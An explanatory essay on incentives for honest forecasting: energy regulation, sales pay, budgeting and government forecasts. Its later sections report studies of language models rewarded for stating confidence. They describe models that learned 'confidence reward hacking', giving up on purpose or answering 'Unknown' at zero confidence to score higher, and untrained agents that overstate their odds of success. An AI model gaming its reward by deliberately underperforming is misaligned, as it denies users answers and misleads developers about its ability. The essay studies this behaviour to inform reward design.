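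Ofgem (2019) chose a different replacement for the gas and transmission companies. It tied each company's sharing rate to how confidently Ofgem could estimate that company's costs. In an example from its earlier consultation, a company has £500 million of costs that Ofgem can estimate confidently and £500 million that it cannot. The rates for the two kinds of cost are 50% and 15%, so the company keeps the average, 32.5%, of any underspending. The company therefore gains £3.25 million from an extra £10 million in its allowance, compared with £5 million at the old rate of 50%.

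The company therefore gains less from padding, particularly if much of its plan is hard to check. But it also gains less from real savings. Ofgem calculated that companies would still benefit financially from underspending at rates as low as 10% to 15%, although they would have less reason to make savings that take a lot of work.

Ofgem also introduced the Business Plan Incentive, which rewards or penalises a company for the quality of its plan. In the consultation version, half of the score depended on how the company's costs compared with Ofgem's estimate, and half on matters such as innovation and service to customers. The largest reward or penalty was 2% of the company's spending allowance. Companies would not see Ofgem's estimate before submitting their plans, which would make it harder to propose costs just above it.

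This incentive does not compare a company's forecast with its later spending, so the company isn't rewarded for making the two match. It still has a reason to persuade Ofgem that high costs are necessary. Judging a plan's quality also gives Ofgem more discretion than applying a formula does, and in 2018 two network companies had asked for a more mechanical and less subjective assessment. Oxera (2020), an economics consultancy, reported that Ofgem later proposed the same approach for local electricity and also proposed to end early acceptance of plans there.

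### Results up to 2025

In its draft decisions for the first settlements under the new approach, Ofgem planned to allow only 45% of the costs that electricity and gas transmission companies had submitted, according to Oxera's *RIIO-2 Draft Determinations*. Most of the reduction came from National Grid Electricity Transmission, which Ofgem thought had not justified how much equipment it wanted to replace.

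The next round also opened with a wide gap between what the companies requested and what Ofgem proposed to allow. Utility Week (2025) reported draft cuts of £3.1 billion for electricity transmission companies, £3.8 billion for gas distributors and £1.6 billion for National Gas, which runs the gas transmission network. Ofgem rejected some projects outright and wanted more detail on others that it accepted were needed. According to Oxera (2025), Ofgem allowed 74% of the companies' baseline requests in its draft decisions and 85% in its final decisions that December. It had allowed 84% in the final decisions of the previous round.

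These figures give no clear sign that the new incentive made forecasts more realistic. If it had, Ofgem might have cut less in the second round, but the share it allowed barely changed. The comparison is rough, because companies asked for different projects in the two rounds and Ofgem may have become stricter. A cut also does not prove that a company padded its request. Ofgem may have restored some of the money between its draft and final decisions because companies supplied better evidence, and some because of bargaining.

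The rewards and penalties were small in 2025. Six of the eight companies received a reward, and the results ranged from a gain of 11.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return on equity to a loss of the same size. For a company with £1 billion of equity, the difference between the best and worst results would be about £2.4 million a year. The company would gain as much from an extra £6 million a year in its allowance if it kept 40% of its underspending.

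A direct test would compare the companies' forecasts for 2021 to 2026 with what they spent and separate real savings from cancelled or postponed work. The forecasts behind the 2025 decisions will take longer to check, because they cover a five-year period that began only in April 2026.

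## Taking the forecast out of the pay formula, or giving it to someone else

Weitzman's formula and Ofgem's scheme both based pay partly on the forecast, with rates meant to reward honest forecasts. A firm can instead pay people only for their results, so that nobody earns more by forecasting low. Or it can get the forecast from someone who does not have to deliver the result.

### The argument for straight-line pay

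Jensen blames gaming on bonuses that depend on budgets, not on budgets themselves. He graphs pay against performance. Under the common plan, with a bonus that runs from 80% to 120% of a manager's target, the line jumps at the bottom of that range and goes flat at the top. Every jump or bend gives the manager a reason to do something that costs the firm money.

If a manager is just short of 80% of her target, one more sale earns her the whole minimum bonus, so she will give up a lot to bring that sale forward. If 80% is out of reach, a worse year won't reduce her bonus, so she delays revenue and books future costs now to make next year's bonus easier to earn. At 120%, she also saves sales for next year. Jensen watched the top managers of one manufacturer change tactics within a few months. In September they announced a 10% price rise from 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before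 the year ended. In November, once it was clear they would miss their bonus targets, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

A pay line that gets steeper as sales rise causes a different problem, because it rewards uneven results. In January 2001 Chrysler began paying its dealers $150 per vehicle if they sold between 75% and 99% of a monthly target, $250 if they reached the target and $500 if they passed 110% of it. A dealer with a target of 100 vehicles would earn $50,000 by selling 100 in each of two months, but $72,000 by selling 80 in the first and 120 in the second. In April Chrysler's sales fell by 18%, while the industry's fell by 10%. Jensen thinks dealers who expected to miss the April target put off sales until May. Chrysler's chief executive blamed confusion about the rules.

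Jensen's remedy is to make pay rise in a straight line with results, regardless of the budget. Suppose a salesperson earns a salary plus $10 for every unit she sells. If she sells 100 units, she earns $1,000 in commission, whether she forecast 80 or 120. If she brings a one-unit order forward, she earns $10 more this quarter and $10 less next quarter. Her commission gives her no reason to bias the forecast or move the order, and the firm can still use budgets for planning. But if promotions depend on meeting the budget, the same incentives return.

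### What a straight line does not fix

Her pay still rises with the sales she reports, so she gains $10 by inventing a sale. Jensen accepts this and says firms will always need good controls and high penalties for false reports.

People also lie to meet goals that pay nothing. In an experiment by Schweitzer, Ordonez and Douma, cited by Jensen, participants who had come close to a goal lied about their performance 35% of the time when they earned nothing for meeting it, and 48% of the time when they earned a reward. Participants with similar results who were only asked to do their best lied 15% of the time. A firm that stops paying for targets but keeps announcing them should therefore still expect some false reports.

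If the firm also stops announcing goals, its workers may put in less effort. According to a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke, about 90% of more than 500 studies found that setting goals had positive results, and one survey put the average gain in real organisations at 16%. Jensen replies that laboratory studies are too short, and the sums too small, for people to work out how to game the goal. His remedy is better only if the firm loses more from gaming than it gains from goals, and he can only guess that this is usually the case. His best example is a machine shop where Donald Roy worked for almost a year and secretly recorded everyone's output. Roy estimated in 1952 that productivity would rise by 33% to 150% if the workers stopped deliberately holding back.

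The remedy is weakest on coordination. Jensen expects managers with no reason to lie to give unbiased forecasts, but they also have no reason to forecast carefully. A salesperson paid $10 a unit loses nothing by forecasting carelessly, whereas Weitzman's formula would pay her more for an accurate forecast. She may also want a particular forecast for reasons unrelated to her bonus formula. Scheele's product managers, whose bonuses depended on revenue, still seem to have forecast high to secure stock.

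### Where the line starts

A straight-line pay formula also needs a starting point, and the salesperson has as much reason to bargain over it as she had to bargain over a target. Suppose she earns $2,000 plus $10 for each unit above 85, and loses $10 for each unit below it. This is the same as a salary of $1,150 plus $10 for every unit, so the 85 only sets the height of the line. But if she gets the 85 reduced to 75, she gains $100 every quarter until someone changes it back.

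The firm could avoid bargaining by giving everyone the same line. But a colleague whose territory can yield only 50 units would then earn $350 less than someone selling 85, perhaps for the same effort, and might leave. To set a fair line for each territory, the manager needs to know what it can yield, which he doesn't.

He might learn it from her past sales, but if he moves the line up after a good year, he brings back the ratchet effect. Jensen proposes setting the lines several years in advance, with increases for expected growth that do not depend on what anyone sells. He concedes that no solution is perfect, because markets change in ways nobody foresaw when the firm set the lines. Managers also have to accept that a salesperson may earn more than the chief executive in a very good year and have a negative bonus in a bad one. To soften the bad years, Jensen suggests paying each bonus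 over about three years and deducting any negative bonus from the unpaid balance.

The magazine CFO reports a survey of 237 companies by the consultancy Towers Perrin, in which the share that linked bonuses to budgets fell from 69% in 1996 to 60% in 2001. Some companies kept targets but stopped taking them from forecasts. DRS Technologies, a defence electronics company, set managers' bonus targets higher when their forecasts looked too low given the previous year's results. This works only if senior managers can recognise a low forecast, and it penalises a manager who honestly expects a bad year.

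### A drug company switches to commissions

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) came close to a field test of straight-line pay. They persuaded a large pharmaceutical company in an emerging economy to change its pay plan in 458 sales territories. Until October 2008, salespeople whose territory reached its quarterly quota earned a lump sum of about 2.5% of that quota. After that, they earned a commission of 8.33% on sales above a new threshold, which the company initially set at 70% of what the quota would have been. Anyone who sold exactly the quota amount earned the same under both plans.

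The researchers estimate that the switch raised sales per salesperson by about 24%, with the largest gains in the least productive territories (around 42% at the 10th percentile and 20% at the 90th). These estimates are uncertain because all the territories switched at once, leaving no group on the old plan for comparison. Before any adjustment, average quarterly sales per salesperson rose by only 10%, which market growth alone could explain, since the country's drug market had been growing at double-digit rates. The 24% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for quotas and other factors, and leaving out quotas more than doubles the estimate.

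Average incentive pay also rose, from about 0.5% of sales to 1.2%, because someone who reached 90% of the old quota now earned a commission instead of nothing. Only 14% of salespeople had been meeting their quotas under the old plan, while 60% passed the lower threshold under the new one. Part of any real improvement may therefore have come from more people being able to earn a reward.

The evidence on timing is stronger, because it comes from comparing sales in adjacent months. Under the bonus plan, territories that had already met their quota with a month to go sold about 34% less than usual in that month and 36% more in the month after. Territories that were hopelessly behind sold 27% less and then 18% more. Salespeople seem to have saved orders for a quarter in which they would count. Under the commission plan, territories that had passed the threshold sold about 32% more than usual in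 the final month, and sales did not fall afterwards. Territories that were far behind still sold less in the final month, but the rise in the following month was too small to distinguish from chance.

Salespeople also changed how they spent their days. They visited pharmacies, which order the drugs, and doctors, who prescribe them. A pharmacist could legally replace a prescribed brand with an equivalent one, so visits to doctors did little for immediate sales. But the company valued those visits for the long term and penalised anyone who made too few. The table shows the average daily visits reported by salespeople who reached their quota or threshold.

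| | Doctors | Pharmacies |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus plan, before reaching it | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Bonus plan, after reaching it | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| Commission plan, before reaching it | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Commission plan, after reaching it | 6.9 | 8.5 |

Under the bonus plan, a salesperson who had met her quota gained nothing from another sale that quarter, so she could visit doctors without losing pay. Under the commission plan, every hour with a doctor cost her money, and visits to doctors across all salespeople fell from 10.1 a day to 7.9. A firm that makes pay linear in results should therefore expect people to neglect work the pay formula does not measure. A bonus ceiling can sometimes protect that work.

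The study supports Jensen's claim that bends in the pay line cause people to shift results between periods. It does not test his claim about honest budgets, because the company set the quotas itself. The new plan also kept one bend, at the threshold, and territories far below it slowed down, as Jensen would predict.

### Companies that gave up budgets

Jensen would keep the budget but stop tying pay to it. Beyond Budgeting, a movement that British consultants started in the late 1990s, goes further and replaces the annual budget. Companies that follow it typically update their forecasts every few months, release money for projects throughout the year, and judge managers against competitors or other branches. Since nobody has to meet the forecast, managers in principle have no reason to bias it.

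The movement's best-known example is Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank that has worked without budgets or individual bonuses since 1970. Employees share a bonus that depends on how the bank performs against other banks, so a manager cannot increase it by forecasting low. The consultancy BCG reports that Handelsbanken has outperformed its competitors' average every year since 1972. The record is impressive, but the unusual freedom the bank gives its branches may have contributed to it. Handelsbanken also became the movement's model because it succeeded, and a consultancy would be less likely to write about a bank that dropped its budget and then did badly.

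Global Network for Advanced Management's *How to Abandon Budgets for the Good of the Company* (2015) describes Sebastian Becker's study of four companies that had abandoned budgets, two of which went back to them. One was a petrochemical company that had hired a new chief executive, finance chief and head of personnel from outside, all of whom were used to budgets. The other was a bank that had switched off its budgeting software overnight, then returned to fixed targets during the economic crisis to regain a sense of control. The two that stayed without budgets, a drug retailer and a maker of heating equipment, were pleased with the results. But Becker chose all four because they had given up budgets, and he says researchers have not found a way to measure the effect on business success.

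A survey by Matejka, Merchant and O'Grady (2020), *An Empirical Investigation of Beyond Budgeting Practices*, compared 80 organisations that had adopted at least some Beyond Budgeting practices with 121 that had not. It found only weak links between combinations of practices and either gaming or how well the organisation's controls worked. Many adopters still relied on a fixed annual budget for decisions, so the results may reflect partial adoption more than the full model. Organisations that needed to coordinate long-term investments were less likely to adopt the practices, which fits the worry that adoption takes away something other people plan around.

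*Moving beyond Beyond Budgeting* (2024) describes another bank, which replaced its corporate budget with a forecasting model it had developed but soon brought the budget back. As a compromise, the bank then set a fixed budget for costs but kept the model's statistical forecasts of revenue. This left less room for the biases that negotiation produces and, in effect, took part of the forecast away from the people who had to deliver the result.

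### Governments that forecast their own deficits

A finance ministry has the same conflict of interest as a division head, because it forecasts the growth and tax revenue that make its own plans look affordable. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that official forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average about both growth and budget balances. The bias was worse in forecasts three years ahead than in shorter-term ones. It was also worse in booms, when a government that expects the boom to last sees no need to save.

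Rules against deficits may make the forecasts worse. Suppose a government must keep its deficit below 3% of national income and is heading for 3.4%. If taxes take 40% of income, the ministry can lower the forecast deficit to about 3% by adding one percentage point to its growth forecast, without cutting any spending. *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality* reports that the optimistic bias was greater among European governments that were subject to budget rules. These governments may also differ from others in other ways, but a rule that applies to a forecast gives the forecaster a reason to adjust it.

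Since 2000, Chile has given part of its budget forecasting to independent panels of experts, who estimate the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit is temporary. These include the price of copper, on which the budget depends heavily. Frankel reports that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms, and that the country built up surpluses during the boom before the 2008–9 recession, so it could afford to ease its budget when the recession came. But this is only one country, and copper prices soared during the boom, which would have made most earlier forecasts look cautious.

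Britain went further in 2010, when it gave the job of producing its official economic and budget forecasts to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR has no budget plans of its own to defend, but through the 2010s it repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover sooner than it did. Independence removes a motive for optimism, but it doesn't make forecasting easier. The OBR's errors suggest that some of the optimism Frankel found in other countries was honest error.

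### What an outside forecaster does not know

Firms have a further reason to give the forecast to someone else, because people bias their forecasts even when their pay does not depend on them. In a laboratory experiment described in *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, giving participants departmental roles without incentives biased their forecasts by 8%. Adding incentives for each role raised the bias to 14%. Removing the incentives, as Jensen proposes, would therefore leave more than half of the bias.

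Oliva and Watson (2009), in *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, studied a consumer electronics company that reorganised its forecasting. Its departments had different incentives, and each had blind spots about the others' work. The company adopted consensus forecasting, in which the departments agree on one forecast. In an earlier article, Oliva and Watson judged that the company had dealt successfully with both problems. INSEAD Knowledge uses the case to illustrate a method in which everyone puts their information into a common folder and then forecasts from that folder alone. A salesperson who wants a low forecast then has to support it with evidence that the factory can also examine. The case covers only one company, and a department can still keep evidence out of the folder.

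A separate forecaster may know much less than the person doing the work. Suppose the salesperson knows before the quarter begins whether her customers will buy 80, 100 or 120 units, and then sells that number. An analyst at headquarters knows only that the three amounts are equally likely.

| | Market takes 80 | Market takes 100 | Market takes 120 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's forecast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 13.3 |
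| Salesperson who shades by 10% | 72 | 90 | 108 | 10 |
| Salesperson who always says 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The analyst is unbiased but less accurate than a salesperson who shades every forecast by 10%. The factory could also correct for steady shading, but not for what the analyst doesn't know. The firm gains by switching to the analyst only if the salesperson shades by more than about 13%, or if her forecast no longer varies with the market. People tend to shade most when they have the most private information, so the firm may be most tempted to replace the salesperson when it would lose the most knowledge by doing so.

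The firm can, however, safely pay the analyst for accuracy. Rewarding a match between forecast and sales gave the salesperson a reason to stop selling when she reached her own forecast. An analyst who forecasts 80 cannot make her stop at 80, so the same reward does little harm here, and a proper scoring rule works roughly as intended, encouraging the analyst to forecast honestly. The arrangement is less safe if the manager turns the analyst's forecast into the salesperson's target, because she may then steer her sales toward it.

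The analyst will probably ask the salesperson for more information, and she can slant her answers, much as network companies could influence Ofgem's baseline through the figures they supplied. The OBR had a similar problem with the Treasury. In October 2024 the OBR reported that, while it was preparing its forecast for the March 2024 budget, the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressures on departments' budgets. If the analyst relies on the salesperson's past sales instead, and the forecast becomes her target, she has a reason to hold back sales.

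Chile's panels largely avoid this problem because they estimate things like the copper price, which they can study without relying on the finance ministry's account of its own plans. A firm could divide the work similarly. The analyst would forecast regional demand from market data and results from comparable territories, and the salesperson would report only what is specific to her customers. She could still bias her part, but the analyst's forecast would limit how far she could blame a low number on the market.

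## Language models scored on forecasts of their own success

A language model trained to state its confidence forecasts a result that it also produces. It answers a question, states the chance that its answer is right, and is scored on both. A firm, by contrast, can give a sales forecast to an analyst who has no part in the sale.

Developers want a model to forecast whether its answers are right because users need to know which ones to check. If a model earns points only for right answers, it loses nothing by guessing or by claiming to be certain. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, with this kind of scoring. It got 40% of its answers right and stated an average confidence of 98%.

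The models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common. If a model sometimes produces an odd reply that scores well, training can make such replies frequent, even if the model does not understand the scoring formula.

### When a wrong answer scores more

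One way to score the confidence is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The model loses (1 − *c*)² if its answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong, where *c* is its stated confidence as a fraction. If its chance of being right is fixed at 30%, it minimizes its average loss by stating 30%, and that loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21.

But the model can lower its own chance of being marked correct. If it replies "Unknown" and states a confidence of 0, the program marks the reply wrong, so the forecast is exactly right and the model loses nothing. Even a model with a 90% chance of answering correctly loses 0.09 on average when it tries to answer, so it also scores better with a non-answer.

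Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, which they define as choosing to answer some questions wrongly, or declining to answer them, with low confidence, to get a higher reward. The salesperson did something similar under the matching reward, when she could earn her full bonus by forecasting 40 units and selling 40, but she still made sales, while the model gives no correct answer to those questions.

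The obvious repair is to add a point for a right answer:

reward = 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)² if the answer is right

reward = −*kc*² if the answer is wrong

The number *k* sets how much the forecast's accuracy counts relative to the answer's. If *k* is 2, and the model with a 30% chance from the earlier example tries and honestly states 30%, it scores 1 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.02 when it is right and −2 × 0.09 = −0.18 when it is wrong. Its average score is 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12. The model still does better by answering wrongly on purpose with a confidence of 0, which scores 0.

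With *k* at 1, the same honest attempt earns 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, an average of 0.09. Trying is now better than making a deliberate error, which always earns 0. The table gives the average reward for honest effort at other chances of success.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Mixed reward, *k* = 2 | Mixed reward, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
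| 30% | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

### Why *k* must not exceed 1

Let *p* be the chance that the model's best attempt is right. If it states that chance honestly, its average reward is

*p*[1 − *k*(1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *p*)*kp*² = *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the model's reward for right answers. The second is the penalty for forecast error, which even an honest forecast incurs when the result is uncertain. The total is negative whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*. With *k* at 2, the model scores higher by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. With *k* at 4, the threshold rises to 75%. If *k* is 1 or less, giving up never raises the score.

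A developer also wants a model to gain from every improvement, such as raising its chance of being right from 20% to 25%. Tan and colleagues' best-effort condition requires the average reward for an honest reply to rise with *p*, the chance of being right. Here the average reward rises at the rate 1 − *k* + 2*kp*. This rate is never negative when *k* is 1 or less. When *k* is above 1, the rate is negative for small *p*, so a model with a very low chance of being right would lower its average reward by improving slightly.

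In its simpler form, the condition requires that a right answer never score below a wrong answer given with the same confidence. At any stated confidence *c*, a right answer earns 1 − *k* + 2*kc* more than a wrong one, so the condition holds when *k* is 1 or less. Tan and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent for any reward under which honest confidence is best. A developer can check a new reward by comparing right and wrong answers at a confidence close to 0.

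The model's point for a right answer corresponds to β in Weitzman's formula, which pays for each unit that an enterprise both forecasts and delivers. If β were zero, an enterprise that forecast and made 40 units would earn as much as one that forecast and made 100. The point has to be large enough to outweigh the points the model loses by being unpredictable, just as the salesperson needed a commission of about $31 a unit before she would pursue the large customer. When *k* is 1 or less, the reward also has the effect of a positive α, because a right answer after a low forecast never scores less than a wrong one.

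Much of this result predates the experiments that confirm it. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani and colleagues proposed the reward with *k* at 1 in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), proved that it encourages both correct answers and honest confidence, and showed that this guarantee holds only when *k* is 1 or less. They trained models on some exploitable rewards but did not demonstrate exploitation on realistic questions. Tan and colleagues extended the theory to cases where the part of the reward given for a right answer depends on the stated confidence, and then looked for exploitation.

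### Training three small models

The researchers used Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion) and Gemma, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They trained Qwen 2.5 on four sets of questions. Two of these, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems. The third, HotpotQA, supplies ten passages with each question, two of which are relevant. For the fourth, the researchers removed two passages from each HotpotQA question so that a third of the questions kept both relevant passages, a third kept one and a third kept neither. They trained Qwen 3 on DeepMath and the altered HotpotQA, and Gemma only on the altered HotpotQA.

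When the reward depended only on how accurate the models' confidence was, they almost entirely stopped answering correctly. Qwen 2.5 got at most 0.03% of answers right on any set, compared with 21% to 95% when it trained on correctness. On the altered HotpotQA, Qwen 3 declined to answer more than 92% of the time. Gemma got nothing right. Yet under one of these rewards, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 46 percentage points before training to half a point, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have thought the training was very successful.

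The mixed rewards produced less uniform results. These are the shares of questions that Qwen 2.5 answered correctly:

| Questions | Correctness alone | Mixed reward, *k* = 1 | Mixed reward, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hardest third | 32% | 31% | 32% |
| DeepMath, easiest third | 53% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepMath, hardest third | 42% | 40% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, all passages | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| HotpotQA, both relevant passages kept | 63% | 63% | 53% |
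| HotpotQA, one relevant passage kept | 43% | 42% | 23% |
| HotpotQA, neither kept | 21% | 20% | 10% |

In the last three rows, the reward with *k* at 2 reduced accuracy by the largest proportion where the model was least likely to be right, as the theory predicts. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward with a logarithmic penalty, under which giving up brings a higher expected reward than trying on any question with less than about a 65% chance of success. With that reward, accuracy in the same three rows fell to 20%, 6% and 2%.

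The researchers printed replies to three questions from the last step of training with *k* set to 2, chosen by hand as typical. For one question, all eight replies named the same television company, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. For another, all eight were non-answers such as "Unknown" or "Not provided", each with a confidence of 0. For the third, the model gave up in six replies and offered an answer in two. Training had taught the model to sort the questions and work on the promising ones.

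A developer can use the formula to work out when giving up yields a higher reward, but not to predict whether a model will learn to give up during training. With *k* at 2, Qwen 2.5's performance barely dropped on BigMath, even on hard problems, but on DeepMath it gave up completely. Qwen 3, trained on DeepMath with the same reward, showed no sign of hacking. Gemma exploited the reward with *k* at 2 but not the logarithmic reward, even though giving up yielded a higher reward on more questions under the logarithmic one. Tan and colleagues do not settle on an explanation for these differences.

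The collapse on DeepMath also went further than the incentive justified. The model could correctly answer 53% of the easiest third of the problems, so some of those must have been worth attempting. It learned only from its own replies, so once it had almost stopped attempting problems, it may have had too few successes left to learn that attempting them would raise its score.

### Losses that look like progress

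Selective hacking can be hard to notice because the model may still improve. Before training, Qwen 3 answered 29% of the altered HotpotQA questions correctly when it had one relevant passage. Training with *k* at 2 raised this to 32%, but training on correctness alone raised it to 43%. A developer who compared the 32% only with the original 29% would have missed the shortfall of 11 percentage points, much as a manager misses the sales lost to the ratchet effect.

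Measures of confidence can improve while a model answers fewer questions correctly. When *k* was raised from 1 to 2, Gemma's average Brier loss improved from 0.21 to 0.12, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. But the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 42% to 30%. Part of its apparent skill came from declining hard questions and then correctly predicting that these non-answers would be marked wrong.

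Even a reward that meets the best-effort condition can provide little reason to try. With *k* at 1, a question that the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly earns only 0.01 on average, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. This may be why Qwen 3, trained with *k* at 1, still declined 25% of the questions with neither relevant passage, about as many as before training, while training on correctness cut the share to 6%. Halving *k* to 0.5 would raise that average to 0.055 but weaken the incentive to state confidence accurately. Weitzman's formula has the same limitation, since a salesperson with low bonus rates forecasts accurately but sells less than she could.

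Another reward that Tan and colleagues tested satisfies the condition but heavily penalises false confidence. Under it, Qwen 2.5 solved only 33% of the easiest third of DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when it trained on correctness. The researchers attribute this to cautious replies rather than hacking. They say heavy penalties favour such replies, which are wrong more often, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

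A low forecast followed by a good result doesn't always mean gaming, either. In some early runs, Qwen 2.5 settled on a confidence of about 10 out of 100 and stayed there as its accuracy improved. In one reply, it said that a passage directly supported its answer, which was correct, but gave a confidence of 10. A manager who saw a salesperson do this would suspect sandbagging. But with *k* at 1, the model scored lower than it would have by stating its real chance of being right. Tan and colleagues think it had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10. When they repeated the runs, the problem mostly disappeared.

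### When "Unknown" is the better answer

Tan and colleagues marked every non-answer wrong, so part of the lost accuracy could reflect caution that some users would welcome. A patient who asks about a drug dose, for example, may be better off with "I don't know" than with a guess that has a 30% chance of being right. This objection is strongest for the questions that had lost both relevant passages.

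But a developer who wants caution can ask for it openly. Kalai and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, describe a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold the developer sets. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. A model therefore scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%, and the developer can count how often it declines.

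With *k* at 2, the 50% threshold is a side effect of the formula. The user also learns less when the model answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, because that confidence refers to the non-answer and the user can't see that the model had a guess with a 30% chance of being right.

Tan and colleagues show that the mixed reward with *k* at 1 is exactly the average quiz score when the threshold is drawn at random, with suitable odds that favor low thresholds over high ones. The model answers and states its confidence before the developer draws the threshold. If the stated confidence is above the threshold, the answer is scored under the quiz rules, and otherwise the model scores 0. This also explains why a model gains nothing by giving up. An honest model's answer counts only when the threshold makes it worth giving, so the model expects to score at least 0, the most a deliberate error could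 score.

### Forecasting the end of a long task

Many models now work as agents, which take dozens of actions to complete one task. A useful forecast covers the whole task, so that a person can step in before the agent wastes hours on something it will not finish. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state at every step their chance of completing the task. Most experiments used a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The tasks included simulated household chores in ALFWorld, which is text-based, and text games in TextWorld.

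In the simplest version, the reward at each step included a point if the task succeeded and a Brier score for the confidence stated at that step. It also included 0.2 for writing the confidence in the right format and up to 0.1 for avoiding extreme values. Apart from these two small additions and a constant, this is the mixed reward with *k* at 1, so the agent should have had no reason to fail on purpose.

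This is easy to get wrong on long tasks. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 10% at each of ten steps and then finds a way to finish the job. If the developer awarded 1 point for success and subtracted all ten Brier losses, success would score 1 − 10 × 0.81, or −7.1, while failure would score −10 × 0.01, or −0.1. The agent would score higher by abandoning the task, which would be a clear case of steering. Subtracting ten forecast losses from a single reward for success has the same effect as setting *k* at 10. Hathidara's method avoids this problem because the reward at every step includes the outcome.

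The agents did not get worse at their tasks. In ALFWorld, they succeeded 20.1% of the time before training and 18.9% to 20.3% afterward, depending on the reward version. In TextWorld, success rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. A larger model with 14 billion parameters went from 36.9% to 38.1% in ALFWorld.

In theory, the point for success protected performance, because it is the only term in the reward that rewards the agent for finishing the task whatever it forecast. The terms for format and for avoiding extremes do not depend on success. No live training run left out the point for success, so the experiments do not prove that it was necessary. Tan and colleagues' results make that likely, since all three of their models stopped answering without such a point. Under the Brier score alone, an agent that succeeds only a fifth of the time would also have a strong reason to give up, because it would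 lose 0.16 on average by trying and nothing by failing on purpose.

The forecasts became more useful. In ALFWorld, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, but this overstates the improvement because, as Hathidara notes, much of it came from the agent learning that it usually fails. The first three steps of each task provide better evidence. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it could do, but in ALFWorld it showed no clear improvement at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

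Hathidara also trained models on recordings of earlier attempts. Those attempts had already succeeded or failed, so the models, like the analyst at headquarters, could not change the result. Their forecasts improved in all three environments tested, including a simulated shop. In two of the three, the number of steps already taken and the length of the replies predicted success about as well as the trained models did, which explains part of the improvement.

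### Untrained agents expect too much of themselves

Without a reward for accurate forecasts, agents err in the other direction, toward overconfidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to three since-superseded models. For each task, a separate copy of the same model explored the code and estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished change. In one version, the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for faults before estimating.

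| Model | Actual success | Forecast beforehand | Forecast after seeing the work | Forecast after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

These models tended to be overconfident and were not sandbagging. Across all forecasts, they gave a confidence of 70% or more for 62% of their failures, but below 30% for only 11% of their successes. They had no reason to forecast low, since nobody in this experiment turned the forecast into a target. Their errors look more like those of Flyvbjerg's construction planners, but the models had no project to win approval for, so optimism without a motive is the closer comparison. This optimism may come from earlier training, since Gemma became extremely overconfident when Tan and colleagues rewarded it for correctness alone.

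Seeing more of the work did not reliably improve the forecasts. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work began than after reading the finished change, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident. In one case, the forecast rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewer saw the code, which then failed. Forecasts made during a task tended to fall as the work went on, but they fell about as much for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed.

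A developer can correct a model's consistent optimism without training the model. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts of finished work to fit its record, and the average gap between forecast and success fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling cannot make the model better at telling successful changes from failed ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed change, the model would give the successful one the higher forecast only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

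Telling the reviewer to look for faults helped in two ways. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad work, which rescaling could have done more easily. The other two models lowered theirs more for work that failed than for work that succeeded. That would make their forecasts better at distinguishing good work from bad, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

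Kaddour and colleagues could check every forecast because each programming task came with tests that the agent could not see. Other work, such as a research report, often has no such tests. A developer who based an agent's reward on its own account of that work would reward any overstatement, unless someone checked the results independently.

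## What the human cases predict about AI advisers scored on whether events match their advice

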